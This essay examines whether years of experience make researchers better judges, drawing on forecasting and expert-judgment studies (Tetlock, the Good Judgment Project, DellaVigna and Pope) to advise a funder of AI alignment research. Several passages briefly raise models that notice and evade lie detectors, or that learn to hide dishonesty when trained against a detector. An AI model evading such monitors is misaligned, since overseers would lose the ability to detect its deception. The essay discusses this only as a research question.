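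Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or absent. In the later version of the theory, the distinction depends on how well the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they learned. Larger samples don't necessarily help if the mismatch is systematic.

Alignment has at least three such mismatches. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have done, and neither does a funder who sees results only from the projects it funded. Chosen candidates may also get better mentors, which makes the choice look wise. Senior researchers can face a milder form of the typhoid physician's problem. If their favourite projects attract the strongest staff and the most computing power, those projects will tend to succeed whether or not they were based on the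 best available idea.

The most important mismatch is between the models people can study and the ones they worry about. Ruth has learned about detectors by watching them work on today's models. The funder wants to know whether they would work on a model capable enough to notice the detector and evade it. Hogarth and colleagues class prediction beyond the range of past data as a wicked problem, except where the environment changes in a way people can learn, as the seasons do. So if detectors lost accuracy at a steady rate over five generations of models, Ruth could reasonably extrapolate to the sixth, but she would not have learned what happens when a model first tries to fool the detector.

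### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think people who have the right kind of experience often don't know it, because an intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut. In either case a single answer comes to mind, with no sign of where it came from.

Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and poor information can be consistent. If five colleagues who heard the same talk all tell Ruth that training against a detector teaches a model to hide, she will feel surer than their one shared source warrants.

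The data on clinicians fit this. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small association between how sure they were and how often they were right. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, experienced nurses and students judged patients' risk in a realistic simulation. The experienced nurses were more confident than the students and generally overconfident, while the students tended to be underconfident. If alignment researchers are similar, Ruth and Tomas will differ more in how sure they sound than in how accurate they are.

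Klein's experts are a partial exception. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their skill ends. Confidence is therefore informative mostly in people whose accuracy the funder could have checked anyway.

### Years that add nothing

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, ask how experts can know so much and predict so badly. They imagine a fatal disease and an expensive drug that prolongs patients' lives. Congress wants to give the drug to the patients whose lives it would extend the most, but only a few specialists can predict who those patients are, and they would rather be searching for a cure. Alignment researchers who rate proposals are in a similar position, since they are trained in doing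 research, which is a different task from predicting its value.

According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter, in some fields training improves prediction but later professional experience doesn't. Graduate students in clinical psychology beat novices at certain assessments, but professionals did no better than the graduate students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. In the terms used for Ruth and Tomas, these fields have an entry step followed by a flat slope.

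Among physicians, performance may even decline with experience. *Systematic review* (2005) collected 62 evaluations that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of them and rose on every outcome in only one. Most of these evaluations can't separate the effect of years in practice from the effect of when a doctor trained, so the decline may reflect outdated knowledge more than failing judgment. Either way, the results give patients little reason to choose the longest-serving doctor.

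The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that nobody should have expected steady improvement from experience. When outcomes are partly random, people drop a correct rule because it failed once, and go back to rules they had already rejected. In a laboratory study by Hoffman and colleagues, participants predicted an outcome from three cues and learned the right answer after every attempt. After 200 attempts, the average participant's predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the outcomes, while the best possible use of the cues would have given 0.94. Prompt, clear feedback was not enough to teach them to use the cues well, even though they got far more of it than most researchers get on anything.

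### What deliberate practice adds

Experience in these studies usually means time on the job, which is a poor form of practice. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that elite performers differ mainly in how much deliberate practice they have done, meaning effortful activity designed to improve performance, such as a violinist repeating the four bars that keep going wrong. Larrick and Feiler explain that people level off when their work stops challenging them. For example, a doctor who sees ten thousand routine cases gets quicker at them but doesn't necessarily get better at difficult ones.

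Later evidence supports a weaker claim. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014) found that deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, and less than 1 per cent in professions. The figure for professions may be so low partly because professional performance is hard to measure, and noisy measurements can hide a real effect. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* concludes that the quality of practice probably matters more than the number of hours.

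Alignment researchers could practise some judgments deliberately. Ruth could take papers she hasn't read, cover the results, write down what she expects, and then check her predictions. At two papers per working day, she would make about 500 scored predictions a year. If Tomas did this for six months and Ruth never had, he might predict experimental results better than she does, but their CVs wouldn't show the difference.

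### The conditions applied to four tasks

The four tasks that go by the name of evaluating research differ a great deal in what they offer a learner.

| Task | Cues | How soon feedback comes | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in finished work | Leaked test data, missing controls, numbers that don't add up | Minutes to days | Clear: anyone with the data can check |
| Predicting experimental results | Earlier results with similar models and methods | Days to months | Clear, if the person wrote the prediction down first |
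| Rating an argument | Gaps in the logic, counterexamples, hidden assumptions | Minutes for a logical slip, years for a claim about future systems | Clear for the slip, otherwise mostly other people's opinions |
| Ranking proposals by importance | Fit with a theory of the danger, neglect by others, the team's past work | Years, or never | Poor: rejected projects never run, and luck and staffing affect the rest |

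The conditions favour experience most in finding errors, and next in predicting results, provided researchers track how accurate their predictions are. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope have compared senior and junior researchers at predicting results. It isn't clear that either condition holds for ranking projects by importance. Stable cues may mark out the projects that will matter, but nobody has seen enough outcomes to know what those cues are.

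Alignment researchers have few outcomes to learn from. A researcher who finishes three projects a year has seen about fifteen turn out well or badly after five years. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day has seen 1,825 outcomes in the same time, more than a hundred times as many.

Fifteen projects are too few even to show whether a person has any skill. Someone who picked projects by tossing a coin, with an even chance of each one working out, would have about a 15 per cent chance of ten or more successes in fifteen. Among a hundred such people, about fifteen would have a record of at least two successes in three, and could easily mistake their luck for good taste. By contrast, a forecaster who guessed whether it would rain, with the same even chance of being right each day, would almost never be right on more than 54 per cent of 1,825 days.

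Even the fifteen outcomes are mostly the wrong kind of feedback. They show whether the experiments worked, whether reviewers liked the paper and whether other people used the method. Neither Ruth nor people who have worked on the problem for twenty years have yet had a clear answer on whether a research agenda will keep far more capable systems safe.

### The case that taste can be learned faster

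Many working researchers would find this too pessimistic. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that research taste is mostly learned and that good habits speed up the learning. He uses "taste" to include choosing projects, knowing which odd results to pursue, and knowing which experiment would distinguish between two explanations.

Nanda compares a new researcher to a neural network that performs badly at first and needs a lot of varied data. The researcher can improve by getting more data and learning more from each piece. New researchers should write down predictions before running experiments and look back afterwards at what went wrong. Before asking a mentor for advice, they should guess the answer, then find out why if the mentor's answer is different.

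Much of Nanda's account agrees with Kahneman and Klein. Nanda says that people learn quickly where feedback takes hours or days, that learning to make strategic choices takes much longer, and that researchers tend to become confident well before they become right. The two accounts disagree about how much the remedies can help.

Guessing a mentor's answers is the most interesting of these methods because it speeds up a slow lesson. Tomas could guess Ruth's opinion of twenty ideas a week and promptly get a clear answer to each. But the answers only tell him what Ruth thinks, so he could learn in months what took her years if she judges well, and will learn her mistakes just as quickly if she doesn't. They can occasionally check her opinions about errors and predictions against data. They can't do this for a project's importance, so the method passes on the mentor's taste without testing it.

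Researchers can also split their work into smaller experiments. Someone who runs two-week experiments would see about 130 outcomes in five years instead of fifteen. That gives them much more practice at predicting results and making everyday decisions within a project. It helps them judge which directions are important only if the directions that produce quick results are also the ones that matter in the end, and they would learn nothing about directions that can't produce a result in two weeks.

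Many alignment researchers bring years of skill from machine learning. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one domain seldom transfers to another, and Nanda warns that taste often carries over badly between fields. Machine learning is close to empirical alignment, however, and Hogarth and colleagues mention the psychologist Edward Thorndike's old theory that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share. By that theory, a machine learning professor who moves into alignment should keep nearly all of their skill at spotting leaked test sets and much of their skill at predicting how models train, but would get little help from that experience in judging arguments about deception.

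People can also learn from the experience of others. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students begin with the results of thousands of past studies, and that we know which mushrooms are poisonous because somebody else ate them. Learning this way greatly expands what a researcher can know about errors and experiments. It can't show which research agendas work, because nobody knows yet, and an untested belief can be shared for a long time, as doctors' belief in bloodletting was for centuries.

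Collective learning also weakens the case for seniority where that case is strongest. If three years of lessons about detectors fit into a good review article, Tomas can read it in an afternoon. Ruth's remaining advantage would be the knowledge she can't write down, which is worth having only if she acquired it under the two conditions.

### Experience that goes out of date

Lessons about AI models become outdated as the models change. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who doesn't realise that the pool of applicants has changed and keeps trusting a rule that fitted the old one. They also discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever hurt them before and so never find out that it has become safe. In the same way, a researcher might avoid a method that failed on the models of 2023 and never find out that it now works.

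Some judgments stay accurate longer than others. A missing control group was a flaw in 2021 and still is, but rules of thumb about which methods work, or what models of a certain size can't do, go out of date much faster.

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher finishes three projects a year and that each year's lessons lose half their value every year after that. After one year, they have three projects' worth of useful experience. After three years, like Ruth, they have 3 + 1.5 + 0.75, or 5.25. After five years the total is about 5.8, and it can never reach six. Ruth would be well ahead of Tomas, who has finished one or two projects, but someone with ten years in the field would be less than one project ahead of Ruth.

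## Whether experts forecast better than others

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock sat in meetings where renowned experts on the Soviet Union made confident predictions. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed that many of the predictions contradicted each other and that counterarguments changed nobody's mind. Readers of Yudkowsky and Christiano on alignment may recognise this pattern. But events would settle many of the political disagreements within a few years, so Tetlock could collect forecasts and wait to see who had judged well.

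### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that took about twenty years and gathered 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting, among them political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged more than twelve years in their specialties. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that, on each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election.

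Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, things they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

Suppose ten governments face elections and three of them lose. Anna gives every government a 30 per cent chance of losing. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help predict which three will lose. Ben gives an 80 per cent chance of losing to each of the three that lose and a 20 per cent chance to each of the seven that win. He separates the two groups perfectly, but his calibration is off, because all the losses he called 80 per cent likely happened and none of those he called 20 per cent likely did.

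Forecasting researchers often combine the two qualities in a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Anna scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10, or 0.21. Ben is off by 0.2 every time and scores 0.04. The score breaks down like this:

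Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Anna has no discrimination and no calibration error, so her score is 0.21. Ben has the maximum discrimination, 0.21, and a calibration error of 0.04.

Ben is the better adviser. Someone who had followed his forecasts for a while would learn to read his 80 per cent as near certainty, but no correction to Anna's forecasts could identify the three governments. A funder choosing between projects is mostly looking for this ability to discriminate between outcomes.

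The average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than a rule that gives each of the three possible outcomes a one-third probability. That rule is harder to beat than it sounds because exactly one of the three outcomes happens on every question, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did much better.

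Forecasters with more years in the field were no more accurate than others, and forecasting within one's own specialty didn't help. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report that qualifications and access to classified information didn't matter either. They say more knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

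But those well-read non-specialists were mostly experts forecasting outside their own fields, not members of the general public. A specialist on Russia did little better on Russia than a specialist on Canada did. The closest group to laypeople, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than the experts. Reaching the level of a well-read non-specialist therefore improves political forecasts a lot, but in this study further specialization added little.

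### What predicted accuracy instead

Forecasters' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called those who know one big thing hedgehogs and those who know many things foxes. Hedgehogs applied a favourite theory everywhere and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from several sources and were quicker to admit doubt. They beat hedgehogs on calibration and discrimination, although their advantage over the simple rules was small at best.

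The foxes also learned more from surprises than the hedgehogs did. They revised their beliefs about 59 per cent as far as their own earlier probabilities implied they should, while the hedgehogs revised theirs 19 per cent as far. A hedgehog has therefore learned much less from twenty years in the field than a fox has, which may partly explain why years of experience predicted so little.

Alignment researchers might share the foxes' tendency to overestimate probabilities when they consider many detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possible futures split into many such scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes, who could imagine a plausible route to nearly every outcome. Similarly, a researcher who lists a dozen ways a lie detector could fail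 and assigns each a sizable probability can end up far too pessimistic about the detector.

In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked in obscurity. Experts with a strong need to reach firm conclusions were also more overconfident, especially about long-range forecasts in their own field. The most important forecasts in alignment are of this kind.

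### How far to trust the study

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy, which are the ones on which experts agree and the public is often wrong. So the study shows that experts are overconfident on disputed questions, but it provides little evidence about settled ones. Caplan's point supports trusting an economist who says that tariffs raise prices, but it supports trusting alignment researchers less, because their field has few settled questions.

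The experts also had little reason to try hard. They answered anonymously, so nobody would know if they did badly, and they probably often answered off the top of their heads. Tetlock doesn't think the results justify ignoring experts, and in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* he calls that reading of the book "somewhat dangerous".

A later analysis found that specialists had an advantage on one topic. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers (average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057). Specialists in border disputes and secession were no better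 than others at predicting which borders would change (0.097 against 0.092).

Only four of the thirteen forecasters in 1988 and eleven of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and there were only three positive cases: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study defined specialists by their training and career focus, so its results don't show whether a specialist with thirty years of experience forecasts better than one with five. But the contrast between the topics makes sense, because a bomb programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist knows how to interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a border can move after a sudden war.

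### Finding good forecasters by keeping score

Forecasting scores might identify good forecasters if CVs don't. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which five research programmes competed to forecast world events, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competitors, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different working conditions.

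The project won the tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. The method did 60 per cent better than the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone, and 40 per cent better than the other programmes.

They attribute the lead to four things. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training people in probabilistic reasoning, and having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets each gave an advantage of about 10 per cent. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35 per cent over a plain average.

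Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that a training module lasting less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in every year of the tournament. Volunteers were assigned to the training at random, so the gain can't come from keener people choosing to be trained. Self-selection of this kind is a problem in nearly every comparison of senior and junior people.

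Each year the project also put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams. Some experts the project consulted expected this to fail. If 3,000 people forecast by guessing, the best 60 will score very well in the first year and about average in the next. The superforecasters didn't slip back towards the average, so their first-year scores must have reflected something more lasting than luck.

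Part of the top forecasters' later success may come from how the project treated them. Working with other strong forecasters, or knowing that the project had singled them out, could have made them try harder. Tetlock and colleagues mention this but had not yet run the experiments that would separate the effects. Even so, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events over two years, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Accuracy correlated with cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge. Knowledge therefore helped among these volunteers, who already knew more about politics than the general population.

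The project identified its best judges without considering how long anyone had studied politics. It could do this because it had hundreds of questions with clear answers, most available within months.

### Do top forecasters beat experts?

Many people concluded from the tournament that talented amateurs outperform professionals, even those with secret information. The most quoted claim is that the best amateurs beat CIA analysts by 30 per cent. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research accept that superforecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but question whether anyone has shown that superforecasters do much better than experts.

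The 30 per cent figure comes from comparing two groups whose forecasts were combined by different methods. The Good Judgment Project used its own algorithm, which it had tuned for accuracy. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. Few analysts traded, so a wrong price could persist for a while. As a commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out, the comparison tests the forecasters and the methods at the same time.

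Combining forecasts can matter more than who makes them. In Tetlock's earlier study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out. Comparing one group's average with another group's individuals therefore favours the averaged group, whoever is in it.

The analysts also chose which questions to answer, so some of them may have been specialists in one region forecasting events in another. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, a fuller version of the critique, reviews the few available studies and concludes that the best forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts, but that the evidence doesn't support the very large advantage people had claimed.

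Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that some of the confusion came from imprecise language on its own website. It has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Its head, Warren Hatch, commented that most of the research critics cite doesn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts.

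*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared two sources of forecasts by intelligence analysts, their written reports and their internal prediction market, and found the market more accurate. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) responds that the market may attract analysts who like making numerical forecasts and are better at it, and that report writers have to defend their judgments to superiors. Neither paper compares senior analysts with junior ones.

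### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

The best evidence that experience helps comes from a Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It examined 1,514 forecasts from reports that fifteen government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa over about six years. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability for internal use, and outside experts then recorded whether the events had happened.

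The forecasts were very good, with 94 per cent on the right side of 50 per cent, and senior analysts did better than juniors. Mandel and Barnes measured discrimination by how often an analyst gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Senior analysts did so for 95.1 per cent of such pairs and juniors for 90.9 per cent, so the seniors got a little over half as many pairs wrong.

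Among these trained professionals, senior analysts did perform better on a task whose answers could be checked. But analysts generally counted as senior only after more than four years in the unit, so a study that sorted alignment researchers the same way would put Ruth, with her three years, in the junior group with Tomas.

The gap also rests on only seven analysts who counted as senior at some point, two of whom had started the period as juniors. One or two gifted analysts among them could produce the difference. Weak analysts leaving before their fifth year could also produce it, even if experience taught the others nothing. The seniors would still be the better forecasters in that case, so readers would still have reason to trust their reports more. But weak researchers would be harder to weed out in alignment, where employers have few outcomes by which to decide who should stay.

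Seniors and juniors also forecast different events. Some of the gap may come from who covered the calmer countries.

Tetlock and Mellers raise other reservations in *Judging political judgment* (2014). They note that 96 per cent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that analysts knew they would have to justify their forecasts. More than half earned nearly perfect scores, so the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked people to rate the difficulty of the questions after the events, when knowing the outcome can make any question look easy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, analysed about 2,000 more forecasts, which analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", and did not find that easy topics explained the good results.

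The analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing each forecast of 75 per cent with 90 per cent, each 90 with 100, and so on cut the average calibration error by almost two thirds. Senior analysts were as underconfident as junior ones. Experience had made them better only at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, a skill this adjustment can't improve.

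### Reputation as a guide to accuracy

Seniority can be measured by years of service or by the esteem of colleagues. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether esteem predicts performance among 123 experts in medicine, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions in their field. They then answered the questions, discussed them and answered again.

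Participants agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between participants' ratings of themselves and others' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94 in each workshop, even where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to be rated higher.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. None of the correlations between esteem and accuracy was statistically significant, before or after discussion, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to be about 0.4 or more to be significant. In five of the six workshops, higher-rated people tended to be closer to the truth after discussion, though in one of those five the tendency was almost zero. The average of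 the six correlations, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in favour of esteem. If esteem and accuracy were unrelated, a result at least that strong would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Esteem probably did predict accuracy slightly, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation.

The average of the group's answers after discussion was about as good as the most esteemed member's own answers, or better. So a funder who can gather a panel for an afternoon gains little from identifying its most esteemed member.

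In a later study with a similar method, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Age, academic title and employer made no clear difference to accuracy. The 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Again, it seems that people with some research experience do better than those with none, but that further seniority adds little.

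### Who was right about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk generally. They forecast alone, then argued in teams over several months, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

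The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' estimate deserves more weight if track record is the best guide to judgment, and some people have dismissed worries about AI for that reason. But the superforecasters earned their records on elections, wars and prices, mostly over periods of less than a year.

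By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and the institute checked the forecasts against them. Across all subjects, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On four questions, covering scores on three tests of language models and when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

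The AI experts therefore beat the generalists on the subject they knew. It is harder to say how much credit they deserve, because all four questions depend on how fast AI would improve, so getting them right is closer to one success than to four. Many of the experts also had ties to the effective altruism movement, where people had expected rapid progress for years, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look like a good forecaster when progress is rapid. Even so, the experts were badly wrong about the Olympiad. Their forecast earns a Brier score of 0.84, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent.

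The check also doesn't settle the dispute about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the near-term questions had little relation to their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk. But that estimate also depends on whether powerful systems would be dangerous and whether people would keep control of them, and test scores don't bear on either question.

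The tournament compared specialists with generalists, so it doesn't show whether an AI researcher with ten years of experience forecasts better than one with two. The institute has since built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts about AI from more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, published in November 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress, and the public expected less progress than either group. The panel will eventually show which groups forecast best over many questions, and it could compare people by years of experience if the institute records them.

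### From forecasting events to judging research

Predicting experimental results is the part of research evaluation most like these tournaments. If Ruth and Tomas each give a probability that the lie detector will catch 90 per cent of planted lies in a model ten times larger, the funder can score them the same way the Good Judgment Project scored its volunteers. The project's methods of an hour's training in probability, discussion in teams and averaging forecasts should also work here, since none of them is specific to politics.

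Research may be harder to forecast than politics in that the forecasters have a stake in it. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, trial leaders gave their trials an average 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but 13 per cent of the trials did. Researchers may be similarly too hopeful when they rate proposals close to their own work.

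Tournament forecasters also don't choose their questions. Someone at the intelligence agency had already decided to ask about oil prices and had written a question with a clear answer. Good researchers often contribute by noticing which question to ask, such as whether training a model against a detector makes it honest or only makes its dishonesty harder to detect. Tournaments don't score this skill, so they will understate the value of experience if it teaches people what to ask.

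Scoring rules can rank two judges in the wrong order for a funder's purposes. Suppose one of twenty proposals will turn out to be a breakthrough and the funder can pay for four. Anna gives each proposal a 5 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.0475. Ben gives a 50 per cent chance to the breakthrough and to three duds, and zero to the rest, for a score of 0.05. Anna's lower score is the better one. But a funder who follows Ben is certain to fund the breakthrough, while one who follows Anna has to pick four at random and has a one in five chance of funding it. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar complaint about forecasting in general, that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III would still score superbly.

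Ben's advantage is in discrimination, where the senior Canadian analysts also beat their juniors. Someone could look for the same advantage among alignment researchers by scoring their picks after the projects had finished, but would have to wait until the breakthrough was recognisable. That might take a year for a detector that works on next year's models. For a theory about systems that don't exist yet, it could take longer than the 25 years over which the proliferation specialists made their forecasts, and those specialists knew from the start what a nuclear test would look like.

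## Whether senior researchers predict experimental results better

Researchers can use experiments to test whether seniority improves judgment without waiting years for events or relying on anyone's opinion. Most of the evidence comes from economics, with a little from AI.

### Academics and a button-pressing task

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and tested 18 ways of motivating them. Some workers earned a cent for every 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross, and some learned only that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000. The versions differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Each version had about 550 workers, so chance had little effect on the average scores.

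Before anyone had seen the full results, 208 academic economists and psychologists of every rank predicted them. They saw the scores for three versions of the experiment (1,521 points with no performance pay, 2,029 with one cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents) and forecast the scores for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope promised five of the forecasters, chosen at random, up to $1,000 each depending on accuracy.

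The academics predicted the results well as a group. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 94 points on average, or about 5 per cent. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96 per cent of them did worse than the group's average forecast. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics reduced the error to 114 points.

Senior academics did not predict the results better than junior ones. Errors were 24 points larger for associate professors and 16 points larger for full professors than for assistant professors, although these gaps shrank and lost statistical significance after adjustment for citations and field. Postdocs and research scientists had slightly smaller errors than assistant professors, which could be chance. The least-cited 30 per cent of the academics were the most accurate. The 147 PhD students who made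 the same forecasts missed by 168 points, almost exactly the same as the professors.

Specialisation didn't help either. Behavioural economists, who study these motives, did no better than other economists. Academics who had published on the subject of a particular version were no better at predicting its result, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 9 points. Having used the same online workers in earlier research didn't help.

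Senior professors didn't take the survey any faster than other respondents, and adjusting for the time people spent didn't change the results. This suggests that the results weren't due to senior professors being too busy to try.

A more serious worry is how DellaVigna and Pope chose the academics. They started mainly from people who had presented at or been invited to leading conferences, and kept those with whom at least one of the two had some connection. An assistant professor who gets such invitations may be unusually able, while a full professor has had decades to receive one. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit of experience. The PhD students' results are some evidence against this, because conference invitations played no part in their selection, though they came from strong departments.

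Averaging the predictions of five academics instead of asking one cut the error by 55 points. The largest gap between professorial ranks was 24 points, in favour of the more junior professors. A funder who wanted accurate predictions would gain more by asking four extra people than by using rank to choose whom to ask.

However, averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. The academics' average forecast was furthest off for workers who earned a cent per 1,000 points. The academics predicted 1,657 points, and the workers scored 1,883. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that a common misreading of earlier research could cause errors like this.

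*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a starker case, in which researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many came back. Economists predicted that strangers would return 69 per cent of empty wallets, 69 per cent of those with $13 in them and 66 per cent of those with $94. The actual rates were 39, 57 and 66 per cent. The economists expected larger sums to make people slightly less honest, but people returned more wallets as the sum increased. Asking more economists who held the same theory wouldn't have improved the prediction.

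### Why error and ranking give different answers

Non-experts did worse than academics at predicting the scores. DellaVigna and Pope's undergraduates missed by 188 points on average, MBA students by 198 and online workers by 272. Online workers did worse on average than random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200, which would have missed by 224.

The gap disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope checked only whether people had put the 15 versions in the right order. The correlation between the forecast order and the true order averaged 0.41 for academics, 0.45 for undergraduates, 0.37 for MBA students and 0.42 for online workers. Only PhD students, at 0.48, differed significantly from the academics, and they did better. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group first, the correlation was 0.95 for online workers and 0.83 for academics.

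An example with three of the versions shows how this can happen. The results are real but rounded, and the forecasters are invented.

| Version | Result | Clara's forecast | Dan's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents whatever the score | 1,600 | 1,750 | 1,300 |
| A cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

Clara misses by 150, 200 and 100 points, an average of 150. Dan misses by 300 every time, so his average error is twice as large. But Dan ranks the incentives correctly, while Clara wrongly thinks the unconditional payment works better than the donation. An employer choosing between the payment and the donation would do better to listen to Dan.

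A quarter of the online workers forecast an average score at least 200 points too low, perhaps because the survey's sliders started at the left. Almost none of the academics were that far off.

DellaVigna and Pope also fitted a statistical model with two types of forecaster. The better type guessed 25 points too low on average, while the worse type guessed 193 points too low and its forecasts were more than twice as scattered. They estimated that 89 per cent of academics and 84 per cent of PhD students belonged to the better type, compared with about three quarters of undergraduates and a third of online workers. Academic training, or selection for it, seems to go with fewer large errors. Most PhD students already avoid those errors, which would leave seniority little room to improve forecasts.

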